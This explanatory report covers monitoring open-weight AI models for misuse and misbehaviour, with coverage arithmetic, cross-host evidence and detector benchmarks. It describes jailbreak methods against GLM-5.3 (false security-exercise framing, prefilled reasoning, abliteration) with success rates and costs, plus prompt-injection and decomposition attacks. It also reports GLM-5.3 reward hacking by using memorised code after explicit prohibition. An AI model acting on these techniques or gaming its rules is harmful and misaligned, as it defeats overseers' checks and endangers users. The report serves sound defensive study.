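# Monitoring open-weight AI models for dangerous behaviour when no one operates them all

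## How open-weight models are run and why no one sees all their use

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are families of open-weight models. Models such as Anthropic's Claude are closed, which means the company that trained them keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. All use of a closed model therefore passes through one company, which can watch for people using it to do harm and for the model itself misbehaving. Nobody can see all the use of an open-weight model, because its copies run on machines owned by many unconnected people and firms. Detecting dangerous behaviour then depends on parties who each see some of the use, and on any public traces of the rest.

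### Weights, copies and changes

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. A junk-mail filter, for example, might learn a large weight for the word "prize" and a small one for "Tuesday". Learning good values for the weights is the expensive part of making a model. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other files.

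Publishing a model's weights does not make it fully open. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the training. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla, a declared advocate of openness, examined sixteen notable open releases in *The state of open source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the data recipe required by the formal definition of open source. The distinction matters little for monitoring, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and change it.

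To run an open-weight model, a person needs its files, a computer with enough memory to hold them, and a program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM are common choices. The request, the computation and the answer can all stay on that computer. OpenAI, which released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, says on its help page that it receives no data from copies run on machines the user controls unless the user chooses to share it.

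Some very large open-weight models run on hardware that individuals can buy. Meta published Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, in October 2026, and Patience (2026) reported in *Edition 15* of an industry newsletter that it runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. Running a model for oneself is still much easier than serving it to thousands of customers or retraining it, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect malicious use of the very largest models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models and publishes weights itself.

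Whoever holds the weights can also alter them, usually by fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on new examples such as legal documents or conversations in Swahili. Other methods merge two models into one, or store the weights less precisely so that the model fits a smaller machine. The person who does this is an adapter, and the altered model is a derivative. Nearly any of these techniques can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers have tried to train models that resist such tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can undo the current protections within minutes. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) described removing guardrails as a job that once took time and deep expertise but had become dramatically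 more accessible and popular by May 2026.

One skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified version. As Tse and colleagues point out, ordinary users can then download and run it without having to modify it themselves. People have already published thousands of these models. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals without whoever is doing it noticing.

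### The view from a single company's servers

The standard of comparison here is the central operator, a single company whose servers handle all use of a model. It knows which account sent each request, what the request was and what the model answered. It can also compare accounts. Suppose one customer asks for help with a program that steals passwords, another asks for a convincing email from a bank, and both paid with the same card. The operator can connect the two conversations, even if neither looks alarming alone.

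An operator that notices a problem can block the user, add a filter, change the model or withdraw it. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The figure shows the scale at which one company can act when every user has to go through its service. It is not a count of dangerous use, because it includes accounts closed for breaking the terms of service or for being in unsupported regions, and it does not measure how much the company missed.

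Withdrawal can be very quick. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July, according to Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

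Even a central operator doesn't see everything. Tse and colleagues note that closed providers have a limited view of what customers do with the answers, and that customers have used the providers' own fine-tuning services to override safeguards. But all use of a closed model passes through a point where someone could monitor it. Whoever monitors it may still fail to recognise harm, and the same is true for open-weight models.

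A developer loses most of these powers once it publishes a model's weights. It no longer sees the accounts, requests or answers, so it cannot compare one user with another. It also cannot block someone who runs a private copy, or make anyone install a correction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can very easily disable filters supplied with a model. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks such filters are worth supplying because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated abusers and give honest firms something to build on.

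After releasing a model's weights, a developer still has some ways to monitor and respond to its use. If it also sells access to the model online, it can see all use of that service. It can take down its own download page, publish a better version, and read complaints; OpenAI has a form where anyone can report content made with gpt-oss. It can also examine modified versions that others publish. Tse and colleagues also suggest learning from abuse of comparable closed models, because people probably attempt similar things with open ones. They concede that these indirect signals do not make up for the developer's inability to see all use of the model.

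A developer can also delay losing control of a model through a staged release, in which it gives access in steps and publishes the weights last. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through an online service, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations were complete.

### Following one model

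Suppose a developer uploads the weights of a model called Heron to a sharing platform, a website such as Hugging Face where people download model files. An adapter downloads a copy, trains it to stop refusing requests and uploads the result as Heron Free. A hosting company runs the original Heron on its servers and sells access. A freight firm that wants to keep its contracts private installs Heron on its own server as an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. A firm that uses a model this way is called a deployer. Someone else downloads Heron Free to a home computer, then disconnects the computer from the internet.

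| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests, use of its own online service, complaints, published derivatives | The release itself, before it happens; later, only its own service and downloads |
| Sharing platform | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts, download counts | New downloads from its site |
| Adapter | Its own changes and training data; public response to the derivative | Publication of the derivative, and its own download page |
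| Hosting company | Customers' accounts, and their requests and answers if it inspects them | A customer's access, a harmful answer, the whole service |
| Freight firm | All that its staff and agent do with the model, if it keeps records | The agent's permissions, or the agent altogether |
| Home user | Everything on that computer | Everything on that computer |

A party that can monitor use may well not do so. A hosting company can promise its customers not to store their requests, and a small firm may never open its logs. Even if all six parties monitored diligently, together they would still see less than a central operator would. A person banned by one hosting company can open an account with another or move to a private machine, and no one is in a position to know that it is the same person.

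Model files also spread by routes that the table leaves out. A home user can give a friend a copy on a disk, and the platform's download count will not change. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, since one downloaded copy may serve a million customers while a thousand others are never run. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking spread and use among the basic problems of managing open-weight models, because it leaves researchers unsure at what stage an intervention would help.

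Information about a model also gets lost as it passes from one party to the next. If the freight firm had picked a derivative instead of the original, it would have had little information beyond the adapter's description. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains, often crossing several jurisdictions, make it easier for a single party to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. Long chains also make it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible.

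### Misuse and misbehaviour

Two kinds of event can happen on these machines, and they need different watchers. Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm. Misbehaviour occurs when a model or agent takes a harmful action that its operator did not intend. If the home user writes fraudulent messages with Heron Free, that is misuse. If the freight firm's agent mistakes a sentence in an email for an instruction and pays a false invoice, that is misbehaviour on the firm's side, though the person who planted the sentence may be misusing a different model.

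The freight firm wants to catch the bad payment, and when it hosts the model itself it still has the records and the authority to switch the agent off. It can also use open-weight tools such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a variant of gpt-oss that checks content against a policy the user writes. On the home computer, only the fraudster has access to the evidence. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point about oversight in general, which depends on users being open about what they do, even those with every reason to hide it. Monitoring by the operator is therefore a reasonable plan against misbehaviour, but it works against misuse only where the operator and the abuser are different people, as when a hosting company watches its customers or an employer its staff.

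Open release also makes a model's own misbehaviour harder to detect and correct. A central operator that sees the same odd failure at fifty customers can recognise a fault in the model and correct it for everyone. If those fifty firms host the model themselves, each sees only its own failure. Tse and colleagues observe that flaws in a popular base model spread to whatever people build on it, and that a correction helps only the downstream developers who adopt it.

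### Why release has no undo

Casper and colleagues illustrate the point with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their harmful impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update went out on 25 April and the company began rolling it back on 28 April. Users got the earlier version back automatically. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose larger version later reached more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but users would have had to switch to it themselves.

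OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Before release, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse itself, and concluded that even then the model stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. Nobody has shown that gpt-oss has a fault like the one OpenAI repaired in GPT-4o, so comparing the two shows only that this remedy is missing for open-weight models, which is what Casper and colleagues claim.

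The UK AI Security Institute judges that taking down a download page can slow a model's spread, and that a developer can make a dangerous model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. People with ordinary purposes will probably switch to the better model, but someone who values the old one for its fault has no reason to.

### What openness gives in return

Users value the permanence that worries safety researchers. An order cut customers off from the two Anthropic models for almost three weeks in June 2026, but no such order could have switched off a copy on a customer's own server. NTIA, a US government agency that reviewed open models in 2024, counted privacy among their benefits because people can use them without sharing data with third parties. A hospital may want this for its patient records. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves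 with a model small enough to run on a phone where there is no signal. The model is useful there because it works offline, but a phone with no signal also sends no record of use to anyone, so outsiders cannot monitor it.

Open weights benefit researchers because some research on how models work internally requires access to them. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims, and Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can test attacks with the same tools real attackers would have. Defenders can adapt a model to look for security flaws and run it on their own premises. How far these benefits offset the risks depends on the model, above all on how capable it is.

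The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be greater. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A model half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

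Open-weight models are also widely used. In a survey of software developers by Mozilla and the firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, although open models reached finished products less often. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights. That ranking leaves out all use outside OpenRouter, including use on private machines, and no one knows how large the private share is.

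## What partial monitoring can achieve in theory

Although the private share of use is unknown, simple arithmetic shows what any given level of coverage can achieve. Coverage is the share of all use that passes through points where someone is monitoring. At those points a detector, usually another model, flags conversations that look harmful. It misses some, and the share it catches is its recall. Some people who intend harm will also leave monitored hosts for unmonitored ones. If d stands for the share who leave, then:

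Share of misuse found = coverage × recall × (1 − d)

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations a day with a model, and 100 of them (1 in 100,000) are harmful. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the harmful conversations (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). These figures are illustrative.

| Illustrative case | Harmful conversations found, out of 100 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
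|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 40% coverage | 36 | About 4,000 | 0.9% |
| 40% coverage, and half the misusers leave | 18 | About 4,000 | 0.4% |

Because the three terms are multiplied, the share of cases found cannot exceed coverage. Even a perfect detector with 40% coverage finds at most 40 of 100 cases. In the last row, raising recall from 90% to 99% would find about two more cases, while keeping the misusers from leaving would find 18 more. Their departure also means that a smaller share of the alerts reviewers check are real, since the number of false alarms stays the same while the number of real cases falls by half.

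The formula probably overstates what partial monitoring can achieve. It assumes that misusers start out spread across hosts like everyone else, but someone planning a fraud may choose a private machine from the beginning. It also counts every case equally. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to well-resourced actors with computing power comparable to a developer's. The last group can leave a monitored host most easily, so the cases that monitoring can still find may be the less dangerous ones.

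For misbehaviour, d should be close to zero. An agent that mistakes an email for an instruction has not chosen its host to avoid detection, so monitoring with 40% coverage would find 36 of every 100 such failures. This would change if a model behaved differently when watched, and Tse and colleagues list the ability to game monitoring among the flaws that could spread from a popular base model.

### Where misusers go

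Displacement has been measured well for car theft, but not for AI. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) studied Lojack, a hidden radio device that helps police find a stolen car. Ford installed it in certain new models in four Mexican states and advertised this, so thieves could know which models had it. The risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the device rose by about 22 a year, so roughly 18% of the prevented thefts moved to other states. There was no clear sign that thieves switched to other models.

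People who misuse AI probably move more readily than car thieves, because they need only a new account or a download, while a thief has to work in another state.

The 18% is also not an estimate of d, because d includes people who leave monitored hosts and then give up. In the example, 40 of the 100 harmful conversations start on monitored hosts, and those hosts lose 20 of them when half the misusers leave. If all 20 continue elsewhere, total misuse stays at 100. If only 18% of them continue, as with the cars, total misuse falls to about 84. The detector finds 18 cases either way, so a count of detections cannot measure how much misuse the monitoring has deterred.

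People who move to unmonitored models can still bring some of their work to a monitored service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. People in the wider effort also ran models on their own machines. OpenAI could see this only because the user kept using ChatGPT for part of the work.

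Whether misusers can tell who is monitoring also matters. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1997) studied Lojack, a tracking device hidden in cars so that thieves could not tell which ones had it. They argue that hidden protection can deter crime against everyone, whereas visible protection, such as a barbed-wire fence, may push crime towards the unprotected. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after Lojack arrived, though other causes may account for part of those falls. Hosting companies might get a similar effect if misusers could not tell which of them monitored. This would not deter misusers who run models on their own machines, because they know that nobody is monitoring them.

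Ayres and Levitt also estimated that people who install the devices receive less than a tenth of their benefit to society, so a free market supplies too few of them. A hosting company has much the same problem, because it pays for the detector and the reviewers and may lose customers who want privacy, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on strangers.

### Rare harm and false alarms

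Even with full coverage, fewer than one alarm in a hundred in the example is real. Harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the harm is.

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusive record. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 1 in 100,000. If the detector then catches only 70% of intrusive records, 58% of alarms are still real, so the false-alarm rate affects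 this share far more than the detection rate does. Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

In the example of 10 million conversations, half the alarms would be real only if the false-positive rate fell to about 1 in 110,000, more than a hundred times lower than the assumed 0.1%. Recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that misuse is rare in the world but not in benchmarks, and reports recall with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless cases. That limit is workable for comparing detectors, but on 10 million conversations it would allow a million false alarms a day.

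A host can wait after one alarm before deciding whether to ban someone. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring them all makes the detection system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise. Waiting helps an AI host if it receives more evidence about the same person, but with open-weight models that evidence may go to a different company.

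### Five weak signs at five hosts

Suppose one person leaves five pieces of evidence, each at a different hosting company, and each piece is 20 times likelier under misuse than under ordinary use. Before any evidence, the odds that a given user is a misuser are 1 to 100,000. Each piece multiplies those odds by 20. A company with one piece would put the odds at 1 to 5,000, far too low to justify a ban. Someone with all five would multiply the original odds by 3.2 million (20 five times over) and put them at 32 to 1 in favour of misuse.

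To illustrate this result, suppose 100 of 10 million users are misusers. Every misuser shows all five signs, and each sign also appears, independently of the others, in one in 20 ordinary users. Searching for one sign would find the 100 misusers and about 500,000 other people, while searching for users with all five would find the misusers and about three others.

This depends on the signs being independent, meaning that an ordinary user who shows one is no more likely to show the others. A computer security student might show all five for the same innocent reason. If the signs always occur together, the last four add no information and the odds stay at 1 to 5,000. If each of the last four only doubles the odds, the odds rise to about 1 to 310.

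Someone must also be able to link the five pieces to one actor. Without the link, each of the five companies is left with odds of 1 to 5,000, and none of them acts. A false link can be worse than no link, because an investigator who treats everyone behind an office's shared internet address as one person may combine several innocent people's coincidences into an accusation.

Linking a user's sessions already improves detection within a single service. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) raised recall from 45% to 75% by adding up what each user had obtained over many sessions instead of judging each session separately. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) also found that per-user records improved detection, although a large amount of harmless use in the same account still raised false alarms. Both papers assume that each user keeps one account, and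 *Magnet* leaves activity spread across several accounts to future work.

Activity spread over several hosts is even harder to monitor. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) showed that people can combine models to cause harm even when each model is safe by itself, so there may be no single harmful answer for any host to find. Companies may also be unable to share their data. *BinaryShield* (2025) gives the example of one company whose business and consumer services cannot exchange raw prompts because of privacy rules.

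Banks have a similar problem, because money launderers use accounts at many institutions. BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes a test run with the Bank of England on artificial data, covering 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks. Each method was allowed to flag the same number of accounts. The banks found 44% of illicit accounts when they worked separately. Analysis of the payment system's data, which covered transfers between all the banks but included little about the customers, found 39%. When the banks added the payment system's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. The improvement was larger for laundering patterns that were new to the models, where detection rose from 33% to 41%. BIS Innovation Hub's earlier Project Aurora, also a simulation, found that analysis across institutions worked better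 than separate monitoring.

An improvement from 44% to 49% is useful but much smaller than the five-sign example might suggest. One likely reason is that the signs overlap, since a bank that knows its customer well already has some of the information the network would add. The banks also had advantages that hosts of open-weight models lack. Their transfers all pass through a common system that can follow an account from one bank to another. The models also learned from labelled examples of laundering, and without those examples the payment system found only 6% of illicit accounts. AI hosts would have to collect confirmed cases of misuse before they could train detectors in the same way.

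### Willing, negligent and hostile operators

All these calculations count a host as monitored only if its operator, the person or firm running the machine, lets a detector run on it. The freight firm that runs Heron as its payments agent is a willing operator, because a bad payment costs it money. A small hosting company that never checks its logs is negligent, and the fraudster running Heron Free on a home computer is hostile.

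| Method | Willing operator | Negligent operator | Hostile operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on requests and answers | Works, within its error rates | Blocks some harm if it comes switched on | Operator removes it |
| Records of use | Operator reads them | May exist unread, and help after harm | Operator deletes or never keeps them |
| Corrections from the developer | Operator installs them | Operator may never install them | Operator ignores them |
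| Scans from the internet | Add little | Can find an exposed server, so that someone can warn its operator | Find only what the operator leaves exposed |
| Watermarks in outputs | Help others recognise the text or image | Help if the model adds them by default | Operator can try to remove them |
| Reports from victims, banks and other services | Useful | Useful, and may be the first warning | Often the only evidence |

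Default settings matter most for negligent operators, who often won't find and install a filter themselves but may not bother to remove one that is already running. Hostile operators will take the trouble to remove it. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning or editing the weights can remove even labelling built into the model.

Better defaults and legal duties can raise coverage among negligent operators, but they do little about hostile ones. If willing operators handled 40% of use and negligent ones another 30%, bringing all the negligent ones up to standard would raise coverage from 40% to 70%. The share of misuse found would rise by less if misusers then moved to the operators handling the remaining 30%.

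### When an incomplete view still helps

Finding 18 cases in 100 is poor protection against any one misuser, but it can give early warning of a method that many people use. If ten people independently take up a new kind of fraud and each has an 18% chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%. One person planning a single catastrophic attack still has an 18% chance of being found. Partial monitoring therefore suits frequent harms much better than rare, extreme ones. It gives no warning of a method that spreads only among people running models on private machines.

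The timing of an alarm also matters. Pramod and colleagues give a detector credit only if its first alarm comes between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. A later alarm cannot prevent that harm, but it can help other hosts recognise the next attempt.

Partial monitoring can also show trends, as long as coverage, recall and d stay fairly steady. If confirmed cases rise from 18 to 36 a day, misuse may have doubled, but the same rise would appear if misusers who had left came back and total misuse stayed the same. Raw alarm counts are less reliable because, with 4,000 false alarms a day, random variation is about 60 alarms, enough to hide 18 extra cases on any given day. A month of data would reduce that problem, but a slight change in the detector's false-positive rate could still look like a change in misuse.

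Investigators have a much easier statistical problem after harm has occurred, because they no longer need to search everyone. If other evidence has narrowed the field to about 1,000 people, three independent pieces of evidence of the same strength as before give odds of 8 to 1 instead of about 1 to 12. The pieces can sometimes come from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a public report by Anthropic let OpenAI connect an influence operation on Anthropic's service to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. A host that keeps no records cannot supply such evidence. A private machine may still hold some, but investigators have to find the machine first.

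## Controlled tests of public models and misuse detectors

A laboratory can test an open-weight model without finding any of the machines that run it. Every unmodified copy has the same weights, so a fault found in one exists in all the others. By publishing its results, the laboratory can warn every firm that hosts the model, which partly makes up for the lack of a central operator. Such tests show what the model can do, but a host or deployer needs a detector on its own machines to see how people are using it.

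### Four tests of the same weights

At least four organisations published tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 between 17 September and 30 October 2026. Anthropic's study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the model could build cyberattacks by itself and whether its safeguards would prevent this.

One benchmark in the study, ExploitBench, gives a model known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model has to write an exploit, code that turns a flaw into a working attack. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders because of its skill at such attacks, succeeded in 56. The difference of six could easily be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required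 taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, never succeeded.

One Anthropic researcher set the model to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

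In a simulated setting, Anthropic tried three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each. Telling the model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of its reasoning for it, as though it had already decided to help, worked 92% of the time. After abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the refusals, the model complied every time. These figures are rough because each method was run only 50 times. The true success rate for the security exercise claim could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%.

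Users of Anthropic's online service cannot write the model's reasoning and do not have its weights, so they can try only the cover story, which Claude refused.

The abliteration took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% for the original, and did no worse on science questions.

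Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, so Vonk cautions that the company profits from the conclusion that open weights are dangerous. But other organisations could download the same files and check without Z.AI's permission. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet in cyber tasks, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

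### One benchmark, three scores

GLM-5.3 has at least three published scores on ExploitBench: 12% from Anthropic, 54.4% from its developer Z.AI (according to Baptista and Chen), and 61.1% from CAISI. Vonk attributes the gap between Anthropic's and CAISI's results to their scoring methods. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits and divided by the total number of attempts. Depending on which score they read, deployers could judge the model weak or strong at writing exploits.

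Results for one model are also a poor guide to the next. In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. The article suggested from this result that alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. By the end of September, Anthropic had recorded 50 complete exploits by GLM-5.3.

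Such tests can prevent less when they come after a model's release. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after Z.AI released the weights, by which time anyone could have downloaded them. A test at that stage can still help deployers choose a model and help defenders anticipate attacks.

### Testing for misbehaviour

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular, a security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 can carry out cyberattacks and whether it follows its operator's instructions. In the attack tests, the model faced 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents, each requiring a series of dependent steps through a simulated network. It refused none and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

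Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which could reveal the planted change. No rule forbade this at first, but when the researchers explicitly prohibited the model from writing out code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by getting around the task's rules.

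If the freight firm tells Heron never to change a supplier's bank details but checks only that suppliers get paid, it will not notice when the agent breaks the rule and still pays correctly. Irregular advises operators to monitor a model's reasoning as well as its actions and results. A firm that hosts its own model can record all the reasoning the model writes.

Outsiders can also test how easily an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page (prompt injection). CAISI found that GLM-5.2 appeared to resist prompt injection better than other Chinese open-weight models. The same evaluation found weaker safeguards against misuse. The model would help develop exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models. People who host a model themselves may remove its safeguards against misuse, but they have little reason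 to remove its resistance to prompt injection, because that protects them.

### What carries over to other copies

In Anthropic's experiment, abliteration removed most of the model's refusals but left its science scores unchanged. Testing the original model therefore gives a fair estimate of what a copy stripped of its safeguards can do, but not of what it will refuse. The test may still underestimate the capabilities of a copy that someone has trained on further examples of attacks, or overestimate those of a copy compressed heavily to fit a small machine.

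The tools around a model also change what it can achieve. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, tests open-weight models on tasks that need one specific skill and in simulated networks where a model must plan and carry out a long attack. A model could do well on the single-skill tasks but fail in the simulated networks because it loses track of its plan, and better note-keeping software might then help it more than better weights. GLM-5.3 achieved its 3 successes out of 13 in Irregular's tests using Irregular's tools, and a criminal group may have better or worse ones.

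Instructions matter just as much. GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in one of Anthropic's tests and none of Irregular's attack scenarios. The testers used different tasks and wording, so the results do not conflict, but neither is a general refusal rate for the model. A deployer has to repeat the relevant tests with its own instructions, tools and copy of the weights, and then keep monitoring the model in use, because no set of tests covers every situation an agent will encounter.

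### How a detector screens a conversation and an agent

The simplest detector to install is a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight examples that a firm can run on its own machines.

Suppose the freight firm installs a guard model alongside Heron. When a clerk types a request, the firm's software first sends it to the guard model with a list of forbidden categories, such as fraud or weapons. The guard model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the software can read the probability the model assigned to "unsafe". If that probability exceeds a threshold the firm chose, the software blocks the request or passes it to a person. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

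If the request passes, Heron writes an answer, and the software withholds it until the guard has checked it together with the request. This second check can catch a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question. It also catches plainly harmful answers to requests that the clerk disguised well enough to pass the first check.

An agent needs a third check because it acts as well as writes. Heron might open an email, look up a supplier, change the supplier's bank details and send a payment. Each step is ordinary in this job, and only the sequence looks like fraud. So the software must send the detector a record of the agent's steps and wait for the result before carrying out the next step. If the detector flags the change of bank details, the software can stop the payment.

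Many guard models were not built to monitor agents. Pramod and colleagues, whose benchmark tests detectors on agents, note that the guard models they used had no category for an agent that obeys a planted instruction. Developers have since designed guards for agents. Pramod and colleagues also tested ordinary language models instructed to act as monitors, and most of their results are for these models. They did not include gpt-oss-safeguard in their comparison.

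### The misuse monitoring benchmark

The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working with a user and tools. It has two tracks, one for each way someone might make the agent cause harm.

In the decomposition track, the user is the attacker and splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests, each harmless enough to pass a filter alone. One transcript starts with a search for information about a company's staff website. The user then asks for an email about security, a new email account, and a message to the company's employees. By the end, the agent has collected employees' passwords, logged in, and sent stolen data to the attacker. The track has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones for comparison, plus a harder version of the harmful set with unrelated requests mixed in.

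In the injection track, the user is innocent and the attack arrives through a tool, for example in an email that the agent reads. The scenarios involve office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. The agent carries out the planted instruction in 1,881 transcripts, while in the other 947 it reads the same instruction but ignores it and finishes the user's task.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 sets of instructions for ordinary models, Llama Guard 4 with two different policies, and Qwen3Guard. They ran all 14 sets on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. They repeated the main sets on other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. A monitor gives each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

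The table gives the main results for Gemma 4, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. "Caught" means the monitor raised an alarm at any point. "In time" means its first alarm came between the first harmful commitment and the completed harm.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: in time | Injection: caught | Injection: in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
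| Reads one message; judges the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads everything so far; judges the intent of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Reads everything so far; judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Picks out quotations from everything so far; judges those | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

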